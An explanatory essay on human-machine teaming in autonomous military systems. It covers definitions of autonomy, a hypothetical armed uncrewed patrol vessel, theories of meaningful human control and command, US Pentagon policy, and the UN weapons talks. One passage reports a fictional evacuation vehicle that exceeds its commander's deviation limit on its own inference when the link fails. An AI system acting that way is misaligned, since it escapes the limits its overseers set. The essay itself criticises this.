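# Human-machine teaming in autonomous military systems and the question of meaningful human oversight

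## What does it mean for people and machines to work as a team in a military system?

Human-machine teaming is the practice of dividing a task between people and partly autonomous machines so that each adjusts to the other's actions. Armed forces use the term broadly, to cover both a fighter pilot who directs a few cheap uncrewed aircraft flying ahead of her and an intelligence analyst whose software picks out vehicles in drone footage. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) includes both kinds and notes that most such work involves software with no physical form. The US Navy's Fifth Fleet set up Task Force 59 in September 2021 to test AI and uncrewed surface vessels.

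### Autonomy belongs to functions

A machine is autonomous at a task when it can carry out that task without human input, relying on its programming and sensor data. This is roughly the definition in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), for which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compiled data on 381 systems. A warship may steer itself by autopilot while people aboard choose what to shoot at, so SIPRI looks at navigation, detection, target selection and firing separately instead of asking whether a whole system is autonomous. Autonomy in targeting raises many legal and ethical problems, while autonomy in navigation may raise few.

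Autonomy also has little to do with sophistication. A landmine follows one rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it falls between two values, and it performs the firing function without human input. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) ask anyone who calls a military system autonomous to specify which functions run on their own, within what limits, and how those limits will hold in operations.

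The three usual categories are remotely operated, semi-autonomous and autonomous systems, as defined in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An operator actively controls a remotely operated platform from a distance, as when a technician drives a bomb-disposal robot from behind cover. A semi-autonomous weapon may search for, track and rank targets and steer itself to impact, but it engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive containing these definitions, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

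Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives examples of semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target, were semi-autonomous because operators largely piloted them and gave up control only for the final dive. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it autonomous under the American definition.

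The boundary between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly fly the whole mission by itself, yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said an operator makes the final call on every engagement. The drone's category therefore depends on its owner's policy rather than on what the hardware can do. The boundary is also unclear because an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier and that has since scattered. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether the operator or the software selected those tanks.

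### In the loop and on the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's position. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can intervene, the human is out of the loop. When an operator does nothing because they are overloaded, asleep or cut off, an in-the-loop weapon holds its fire, but an on-the-loop weapon shoots.

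These positions can change during a mission. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, lists the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defence system as weapons with several modes of autonomy, so a crew can move from one position to the other by changing a setting. According to a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an unpublished US targeting doctrine describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements need not conflict, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine concerns the future.

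### One patrol, step by step

The following patrol is hypothetical, but its elements are ordinary. A navy sends an uncrewed vessel the size of a fishing boat to watch the water above an undersea cable for three days. The vessel carries radar, cameras and a machine gun, and an operator monitors it from a control centre ashore. The gun mount can keep a target in its sights, but it fires only on the operator's command. Designers choose what a vessel does when its radio link fails, and this one has cautious settings.

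In the mission order, a commander decides where the vessel goes, for how long, what sort of contact it should report, and what force the operator may use. Although the communications link does not matter yet, someone has to decide at this stage what the vessel will do if the link fails later, because nobody will be able to instruct it then.

In route planning, software proposes a route and the operator accepts or edits it. *What factors may influence decision-making in the operation of Maritime autonomous surface ships?* (2022), a review, describes a scheme that puts a safety margin on either side of a programmed route. If the ship leaves the margin, the operator takes over or watches while the software finds a new path. If the link to the operator fails, the ship keeps to the last route the operator approved, which may by then be a poor one.

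*Sensing.* Many times a second, software determines which radar returns and camera pixels represent a boat. No person takes part at that moment, although developers chose the training images months earlier and set how strong a match the software needs before it reports an object. The software also makes errors that no human would. SIPRI cites an experiment in which researchers imperceptibly altered a picture of a lion and a vision system labelled it a library. If the link fails, the sensors keep working, but the one person who might have caught such a mistake can no longer see what they detect.

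*Collision avoidance.* The international collision regulations (COLREGs) set out who gives way at sea. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side keeps clear; when they meet head-on, both turn to starboard. Programmers can encode these rules, but have a harder time with those that call for judgement, such as the duty to take precautions that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require. The software turns the vessel without asking the operator, who is on the loop. It has to keep doing so when the communications link is down, because waiting for a human would be dangerous.

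On the second night, a small boat with no transponder signal stops above the cable. The software matches this to the criteria in the mission order and raises a flag. The flag doesn't establish what the boat is doing, but it determines what the operator looks at, and a human may never see a boat that the software doesn't flag. If the link is down, the vessel stores the flag and nobody reads it until contact returns.

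When the ship calls on a human, the operator receives an image, a track and an alert. She can dismiss the alert, order another pass or wake the commander. By then she has been looking at an empty sea for hours. People who monitor a quiet ship risk boredom and need time to catch up with the situation, according to *What factors may influence decision-making*, and an operator ashore lacks the feel for the ship's motion and surroundings that a crew aboard would have. If the link fails at this point, the ship follows its stored orders to keep a safe distance, follow the boat for an hour and then return to its route.

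The commander, with a legal adviser on the line, decides whether to hail the boat, send a crewed ship, authorise fire or leave it alone. The operator carries out the decision. If the link fails, the gun does not fire because nobody can give the command. The American directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. If a weapon cannot keep an engagement within its intended limits, the directive requires it to break off or get further input from its operator. It does not prescribe a single response to a lost link.

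If the commander had authorised the gun to fire at any boat that met the criteria, the vessel would be an autonomous weapon, and a lost link would no longer stop it. The hull, the sensors and most of the software would be the same. A navy has a reason to make that change when an enemy jams its radios. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone, which Russia deployed in February 2025, is autonomous. Just Security reports that the drone can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly select and attack targets there.

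### What makes it a team

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper from a British and an American think tank, defines teaming by a feedback loop between human and machine that changes the behaviour of both. The patrol has such a loop, because the operator's settings limit what the vessel does and the vessel's flag changes what the operator does next. The paper classes artillery as a mere tool, because the gunner can predict what the gun will do and it produces no information or behaviour of its own that he has to take into account. The definition also excludes full autonomy, in which people do nothing after design and launch.

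Commanding a subordinate is also different. A lieutenant who hears "keep an eye on the cable" knows why the cable matters. He can ask what the order means, refuse it if it is unlawful, and be court-martialed for what he does. Annett and Giordano write that current systems cannot accurately interpret intent or weigh the moral consequences of an action. So the commander can trust the lieutenant to fill gaps in an order sensibly, but someone has to foresee the gaps in the vessel's orders or accept whatever the software does.

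Critics object to the word "teammate" because it credits a machine with understanding and responsibility that it lacks. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) describe the US military's ambition to treat intelligent machines as partners, and grant that the systems of the day were "still largely tools and not true teammates". Yet they also ask what it would take for troops to trust an AI partner as they trust their fellow soldiers. Critics fear this shift towards treating machines as comrades, because trust in a fellow soldier rests partly on his understanding what is at stake and answering for what he does. Stensson and Jansson, cited by SIPRI, object similarly to the word "autonomous", arguing that it implies qualities no technology can have.

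Defenders of the term "team" reply that it describes how people and machines work together, without implying anything about the machine's inner life. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called all autonomous systems "joint human-machine cognitive systems" and said that no system is fully autonomous, just as no sailor is. Kaushal and colleagues also define a team by its members' interdependence.

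The reply holds for the division of labour, but not for responsibility. No operator could study every radar return for three days, and the software could not judge whether the small boat was fishing or sabotaging a cable. Better software may well weaken the objection about understanding (the 2021 verdict is already old by the standards of AI), but it will not make a machine answerable to a court martial. "Team" is a fair name for the shared work as long as nobody assigns the machine part of the blame. The Pentagon's own ethical principles keep its personnel responsible for how AI systems are developed and used.

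### The people who share oversight

Responsibility among the humans is itself spread out. Annett and Giordano divide oversight between the architects who write a system's basic logic, the commanders who set the limits of a mission, and the field supervisors who can override the system as it runs. The American directive also gives duties to testers and lawyers. For the patrol vessel, the division looks roughly like this:

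| Person | What they can change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Detection thresholds, the operator's display, the available responses to a lost link | During design, and in later software updates |
| Tester | The trial conditions, and the verdict on whether the evidence supports use | Before fielding, and again after significant changes |
| Legal adviser | Advice on whether the weapon, and a particular use of it, is lawful | At purchase or modification, and during operations |
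| Commander | The area, duration, permitted force, and whether to send the vessel at all | Before the mission, and during it while the link holds |
| Operator | The route, which functions are switched on, and whether the gun fires | During the mission, while the link holds |

When each person acts matters as much as what they have the power to do. By the time the flag appears on the operator's screen, the developer has long since set the detection threshold and the tester has accepted it. Although the operator can refuse to fire, she cannot lower the threshold that hid a second boat from her, and she may have no way of knowing the boat was there. Meaningful human control, the phrase diplomats and philosophers use for what a use of force should require, therefore depends on much more than the person at the screen. Field trials are appealing partly because they bring operators and engineers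 together while a setting like that is still easy to change.

Such tuning requires somebody to watch the vessel, notice the missed boat, work out why the software missed it, and check that the fix has broken nothing else. A navy can do this for one vessel, but the Pentagon is planning for far more. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new four-star command, with a mission to rapidly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", should begin operating by October 2027.

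Suppose, for illustration, that each vessel raises four flags a day and each flag takes an operator ten minutes. One vessel then needs 40 minutes of attention a day. A hundred need about 67 hours, or nearly three operators on duty around the clock, not counting time spent finding out why any flag was wrong. A shipyard can add vessels faster than a navy can add people who understand how they behave. This raises the question of whether human oversight can stay meaningful if the fleet grows faster than the attention available for tuning and supervising it.

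## What would count as meaningful human oversight, and do present rules require it?

Judging whether oversight survives as a fleet grows requires a way to tell real oversight from a formality. The usual starting point is the phrase "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. The British government had promised that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 wanted to know what kind of control it meant, since even someone who presses a button whenever a screen lights up controls the weapon in some sense.

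In a second paper that year, written for diplomats, Article 36 asked that the people who plan and carry out an attack have adequate information about the target and its surroundings and answer for the result, and that a human start the attack by a deliberate act. By 2014 the phrase was central to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Its vagueness probably helped it spread. Liu and Xu describe it as common ground between supporters and critics of autonomous technology, though they disagree about how to put it into practice. Liu and Xu also note that the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous.

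### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an act when it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. A man who steals under hypnosis lacks this kind of control because he would have stolen no matter how good the reasons against it were. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and derived two conditions from it.

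The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behavior to vary with the relevant people's reasons for wanting it to act or hold back, and with the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to accept that others can rightly hold them responsible for it.

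In one version of the undersea cable example, the commander has authorised the patrol vessel's gun to fire at any boat that meets the criteria. Suppose the criteria are that the boat is small, sends no transponder signal and has been over the cable for ten minutes. A fishing boat with a dead engine and a flat battery would meet all three. The commander would want the gun to hold fire, but the software cannot detect distress, so the vessel would treat the fishermen the same way as saboteurs. The vessel therefore fails tracking, even though its software works as its designers intended.

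Tracing can fail on the same vessel if the developer, commander and operator together know enough to foresee the mistake, but none of them does alone. The developer knows how the detector classifies a drifting boat, but does not know that local fishermen switch off their transponders to hide fishing grounds from rivals. The commander knows about the fishermen, but never learned how the software treats a drifting boat. The operator came on shift six hours after the order went out.

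Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the other. Suppose the commander learns at the trials that the vessel cannot distinguish a breakdown from sabotage, and authorises the gun anyway. Tracing holds because he understood the risk and can answer for it, but tracking still fails. Or suppose the vessel holds fire in all the right cases, but the only engineer who knew why has left the supplier. Tracking holds, but tracing fails, at least until somebody else learns the system.

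Neither condition requires a live operator, so a vessel with no one watching could satisfy both if its orders were narrow enough and its commander understood them. An operator with a live picture and a fire button but only eight seconds to decide might still not meet either one. The conditions are hard to apply, and Liu and Xu call meaningful human control more a philosophy of control than an actionable theory. For example, an engineer cannot test whether the vessel "responds to the relevant reasons" until someone lists those reasons (disabled boats, people who surrender, the navy's own divers) and decides how often the vessel may get each one wrong. It is also unclear whose reasons count if the commander and the legal adviser disagree.

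### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to drop "control" from the phrase altogether. Their model is mission command, a doctrine of Prussian origin that most Western armies now profess. A superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the points at which the machine must report back, and the machine decides the rest. (Devitt had used the term in 2023 for a related proposal, modelled on the directives in which patients settle in advance what doctors may do.)

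They object to constant supervision because it needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam, and because every channel through which an operator can intervene is also one that an enemy can attack. It also slows the machine down, which removes the speed that made it worth buying. They find it paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict them until a human can direct every action. They add that armies don't make responsibility depend on constant supervision, since a captain whose platoon has gone out of radio range still answers for the orders she gave it.

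They illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A soldier is badly wounded, the airspace is too dangerous for a helicopter, and the commander entrusts the soldier to an uncrewed ground vehicle. It offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered one. He tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. Dust on the trail slows the vehicle, but this adds only 2 to 3%, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the trail, and going around it would add 7%. The vehicle messages the commander but can't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the notification reaches him partway through it.

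Hepworth and colleagues count this as mission command working well, but the machine exceeded its commander's limit because it inferred that he would have wanted it to. That seems fine for an ambulance, where a wrong guess would mean a few lost minutes or a breakdown. If the armed patrol vessel followed the same logic, a lost link would loosen the limits on its gun when nobody could correct it. Command by prior orders therefore depends on limits that stay fixed when the commander is out of reach.

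A second difficulty is that the proposal depends on the machine reading the commander's intent correctly, and nobody yet knows how to test for that ability. Hepworth and colleagues concede that research so far has measured only how well humans understand machines, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". They also grant that trust can go only one way, from the human to the machine.

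The two camps differ less than their terms suggest. Hepworth and colleagues take meaningful human control to be a supervisory relationship, with direct oversight and the capacity to intervene. That fits much of the diplomatic debate, but the 2018 account already did not require supervision in real time. Hepworth and colleagues add the idea that a commander can write the relevant reasons into the order. The tracking condition is still needed to assess whether the machine's behaviour fits those reasons once the situation has changed.

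### Five tests

Hepworth and colleagues also report four features that Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020) found across existing definitions of meaningful human control. Operators have enough training and experience, and a system that gives them clear information. They have a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The system is predictable and reliable, because its makers designed it well and tested it extensively. And an accountability framework covers the system from design to disposal. Some of these features contain two requirements that can fail separately, so it is more useful to split them up into five tests:

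- Information: does the person receive the facts that would change the decision, including facts that the software didn't flag?
- Understanding: does the person know what the system can and cannot do in these conditions, well enough to predict its behaviour?
- Time: can the person take in the information and think before the system acts, given everything else they are watching?
- Power to intervene: can the person change or stop what the system does, and will the command actually reach it?
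- Accountability: does a named person answer for the decision, and did that person have the other four when they made it?

The operator of the cable patrol could refuse to fire, but she failed the information test because the software could hide a second boat from her. Passing one test can also help an operator pass another. An operator with a poor picture but plenty of time can order another pass and get a better one. Extra time helps much less when she doesn't understand the system, or when automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence) leads her to agree with whatever the screen shows.

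The five tests assess who made each decision and how well placed they were to make it. A commander can pass all five before launch if nothing that matters changes afterwards, so the tests don't depend on somebody watching live. They don't favour the command model either.

### Why the laws of war are thought to require them

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

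Each rule seems to depend on some of the tests being met. Nobody can distinguish a fishing boat from a saboteur without information about the boat. To weigh harm against advantage, someone has to understand what the weapon is likely to do and make a value judgement that sensor readings cannot settle. Someone who must call off a mistaken attack needs time to notice the mistake and the power to stop the attack. On accountability, the law places its obligations on states and people, who cannot pass them to a machine.

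This argument establishes that humans must make the judgements but not when they must make them, which is the subject of most of the legal disagreement. If a commander may judge distinction and proportionality in advance, for a whole area and a whole evening, the law requires good preparation but not a live operator. If the commander must make these judgements at the moment of each strike, the law rules out most autonomous weapons.

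How long a targeting judgement stays reliable depends on the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature, and will almost always still be one an hour later. A civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only through its use, and may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon arrives. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. It would also ban those designed or used to be triggered by the presence of people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which they wouldn't risk killing civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender.

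### Does ethical use require a live teammate?

Some advocates of human-machine teaming go further and argue that ethical deployment requires the person and the machine to keep adjusting to each other throughout the mission. The opposing view is that a system with tight enough limits needs no live supervisor. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the question also came up in the diplomatic talks, where the chair asked delegates whether, in some situations, people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before a weapon selects and engages a target.

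The bounds are fairly standard. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), in its draft of 18 December 2025, lists the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements. A ship's gun, for example, might fire only at incoming missiles, in open sea, for the few minutes of an attack. A supervisor would learn almost nothing in those minutes that could improve on the decision to switch the gun on, and his hesitation could sink the ship. He should be able to switch it off, but the ethical judgments are made earlier, when people test the gun and choose when to activate it.

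However, setting bounds relies on predicting what will turn up inside them, and the predictions get less reliable as the bounds get looser. Suppose an unexpected civilian boat enters a patrol area at random, on average once every ten hours. If the vessel's gun is live for 20 minutes, the chance of such a boat appearing in that time is about 3%. Over a three-day patrol, it is above 99.9%. Limiting each vessel's time also doesn't cap the number of encounters across a fleet. A hundred vessels that each keep to 20 minutes, in separate areas with similar traffic, would meet about three such boats in total.

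Ethical use does not always require live teaming. The need for a live supervisor depends on how likely it is that, after the last human judgement, a fact will arise that would change the decision but that the machine couldn't recognise. Such facts are rare in missile defence and common with small boats near a coast, where a boat may be a target only because of what its crew is doing at the time. Adjustment between missions is much harder to do without. Someone has to find out what the vessel met inside its bounds and redraw them, or the commander's predictions will never improve.

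### The American directive

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is the rule that applies most directly to the American fleet. Its 2023 edition requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. In a 2018 paper for the treaty talks, the US government explained that this judgement can consist of human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not mean manual control of it. On this point, American policy was close to the idea of meaningful human command well before Hepworth and colleagues wrote.

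The more concrete requirements concern preparation. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete engagements within the time frame and area its commander and operator intend. Testers must check the system again after changes. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must provide adequate training and doctrine so that operators and commanders know what the weapon can't do.

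An autonomous weapon also needs senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The department's top officials for policy and for research or procurement carry out the review with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Several kinds of weapon skip this step:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks on them;
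- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects such as incoming drones;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, though not the legal part of it.

The exemptions depend on how a weapon is used. The navy needs no senior review to use the cable patrol vessel's gun, with an operator supervising, against drones that attack the vessel, but it does need one if the same gun will choose among small boats to protect the cable. A commander could move from one use to the other by changing the mission order, and the senior officials would know only if someone told them.

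In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive in the memorandum NSPM-11, due within 90 days, by 3 September. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The list of exemptions, the number of reviews and the duty to retest after a modification determine how much scrutiny a given vessel gets. The well-known phrase about human judgement is probably the least informative place to look for a substantive change, because the wording can stay the same while practice changes.

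A supplier can also set limits through its contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate, and they designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that also deters other contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court. Amodei's argument concerns the understanding test, since nobody can predict a system that fails in ways its own maker can't anticipate. But a contract clause is a weak form of oversight, because the customer can go to another supplier.

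### The treaty talks

States have argued about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems met for 30 days to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

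The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the phrase that has replaced "meaningful human control" in these talks. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack. Under the draft, states should restrict the scale of an operation, test weapons in realistic simulations, train the people who use them, provide understandable interfaces and take steps against automation bias. They should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies or engages targets. A weapon should not be able to significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. This would rule out the ambulance's improvised detour if the vehicle were a weapon and the change counted as significant.

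Under one measure, a weapon should allow people to deactivate it in time "and/or" have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it automatically. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can recall but that destroys itself after an hour appears to comply. The self-destruct mechanism limits the damage the drone can do, but it doesn't allow a human to intervene.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development. The changes also narrowed the text from international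 law in general to humanitarian law. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), had affirmed that human rights law applies as well.

The loss of design and development from the text may matter most for the oversight of an uncrewed vessel. A text that addresses only use leaves out the developer, who sets the detection threshold. The cuts to predictability and explainability also weaken the understanding test. The ICRC had urged states to keep those requirements because they give practical effect to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Some of what was cut may survive elsewhere in the report. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records the group's chair describing measures for various stages of a weapon's life. These measures rest on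 a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations".

The group did make progress on defining "specific group of targets", a phrase that had raised the same ambiguity as the American directive. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair recorded that the phrase means a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. Under this definition, "that column of tanks" is a specific group, while "any tank in this valley" is only a category. The definition doesn't fully settle the case of a column that scatters before the weapon arrives.

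At the same session, Turkey's delegate said that it reads the text's references to control and human judgement as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The first point would deprive the references of most of their force. The second is more reasonable, and a supporter of meaningful human command could accept it.

The convention's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Khaama Press. They argue that technology is advancing faster than diplomacy and that national interpretations will diverge. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for bans on weapons that target people and on systems that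 humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

Russia holds that existing law covers these weapons. At the September meeting, its delegate accepted that human control is important for compliance, but said each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States preferred guidelines to a treaty. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites an NPR report of a US proposal to draft non-binding guidelines over five years. The Russian view has some merit, since the three rules apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. But if each state decides for itself what control means, other states cannot tell whether its weapons are under human control.

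The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives a detailed account of the last night, though he favours a treaty and relies partly on corridor talk. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

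The expert group has a mandate to develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and is to recommend its legal form in 2028. States did not commit to a binding treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on an October resolution of a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Treaty supporters may now turn to the full General Assembly, where no single state can veto the outcome, but the main producers of these weapons probably wouldn't join the resulting treaty.

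### What the rules cover

The table below roughly compares the present and proposed rules against the five tests. The last column refers to the December 2025 draft, which was broader than the text the group adopted in September.

| Test | Laws of war | US directive (2023) | GGE on LAWS draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Feasible checks on the target | Clear interface that shows the system's status | Understandable interface |
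| Understanding | Implied by the duty to foresee harm | Realistic testing, and training in the weapon's limits | Testing and training, and a ban where nobody can anticipate the effects |
| Time | Implied by the duty to call off a mistaken attack | Time limits on the engagement, none for the operator's decision | Limits on duration, and "timely" deactivation |
| Power to intervene | Duty to cancel or suspend a mistaken attack | Procedures to switch functions on and off | Deactivation by people or by the weapon itself |
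| Accountability | States and individuals | Senior approval, with exemptions, and duties on commanders and operators | A responsible chain of command, and investigation of incidents |
| Minimum time or training per system | None | None | None |

Accountability gets the fullest treatment and time the least, which is unsurprising, since lawyers and officials know how to assign blame. The directive and the draft both limit how long a weapon may act, but neither sets a minimum time for a person to think or limits how many other machines may need that person's attention.

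Present rules set no minimum for human oversight. They use words like "adequate" and "appropriate", under which a navy can go from one operator per vessel to one for every fifty without changing its policy. A regulator could set a minimum for each system, much as aviation authorities require pilots to qualify separately on each type of large aircraft. A single figure for all systems would be absurd, because a gun that stops missiles and a vessel that watches a cable for three days need very different reaction times. A navy could instead certify a vessel on the condition that its operators have spent a set number of hours with that model and get at least a set number of seconds per alert.

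## How is an uncrewed vessel tuned in field tests, and does that improve its decisions?

Before a navy can certify an uncrewed vessel, it must get the vessel's behaviour right, and some of that work can happen only at sea. Field tuning means changing a system's software, settings or operating limits during or just after a trial, in response to what the system did. Engineers record an encounter, sailors judge it, and together they look for the cause of any problem. The engineers make a change, repeat their earlier tests to check that nothing else has broken, and send the vessel out again.

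### From an awkward turn to a new version

Testers first record what is around the vessel, because they can't judge a manoeuvre without knowing what the vessel was reacting to. If a fishing boat is missing from the log, for example, a sensible turn to avoid it looks like an error. Heistand and Payne (2025), in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, collect the position, speed and course of every vessel within detection range.

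Early in development, it is enough for an experienced mariner to say whether a manoeuvre was acceptable. Once the software is decent, two versions may both be acceptable, and the developers want to know which is better. Heistand and Payne therefore score each encounter from 0 to 1 on twelve measures of safety, compliance with the collision rules and progress with the mission, and take a weighted average. The closest distance between the vessels counts three times as much as an ordinary measure and crossing the other vessel's bow counts double, and a zero on either fails the whole run.

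In one simulation, an uncrewed vessel has to give way to a ship crossing its path. It does, but it changes course and speed several times and passes 1.89 nautical miles from the ship, when the limit is 2. This run scores 0.74. In a second run, the vessel makes one obvious turn, keeps its speed and passes behind the ship at 1.97 nautical miles, which scores 0.99. Both runs avoid a collision, but in the first, the other crew would have struggled to predict what the vessel was about to do.

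Engineers next look for the cause of the problem. If a vessel keeps turning when there is nothing to avoid, the fault may lie in a sensor, such as a camera with spray on its lens, or in perception software that mistakes a rain cloud for a ship. A planning rule may recalculate the course so often that the vessel wavers. The interface may be to blame if an operator misreads the display and orders a needless turn. Operators may also have set the wrong minimum passing distance, since two miles is reasonable in mid-ocean but far too large in a busy strait. A wrong diagnosis can make things worse. If engineers raise the detection threshold when the planning rule was at fault, the vessel detects less and the bad rule stays in place.

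The change should match the cause. Engineers can move a threshold, rewrite a rule, retrain the model that interprets the sensor data, or leave the software alone and restrict when the vessel may sail, for example by keeping it in port when waves exceed a certain height. An operating limit is the easiest of these changes to check and retraining is the hardest, since a model retrained on a thousand new pictures of rain may also classify boats differently in unintended ways.

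Regression tests are supposed to catch this. The US Navy set up a Rapid Autonomy Integration Lab to run them. Seapower's *Navy Implements New Process to Standardize Development of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* describes the lab as part of a six-phase process for developing, testing and certifying autonomy software. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, the lab tests each new piece of software alone, then again after integrating it with the rest, before putting it on a vehicle. Simulation makes much of this testing inexpensive. Heistand and Payne have not yet set a pass mark, but they suggest deriving one by scoring certified human ship handlers in the same simulated encounters.

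Repeating old tests also finds only the failures that somebody thought to test for. *Improving Evaluation Methodology for Autonomous Surface Vessel COLREGS Compliance* describes a method that uses earlier results to choose new simulated encounters and search for the points where a vessel's behaviour breaks down. Its analysis of one candidate vessel found that conventional tests did not fully check the software's range of behaviour.

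When the vessel sails again, the test conditions determine what the results can show. Heistand and Payne ran their sea tests on days with light winds and low waves, kept stray vessels out of the encounters, and started each encounter far enough away for the software to have a stable track of the other boat. This is a good way to compare two versions of the steering logic because it limits other influences on the result. For the same reason, it reveals little about how the whole vessel copes with a crowded sea in bad weather.

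### Setting a detection threshold

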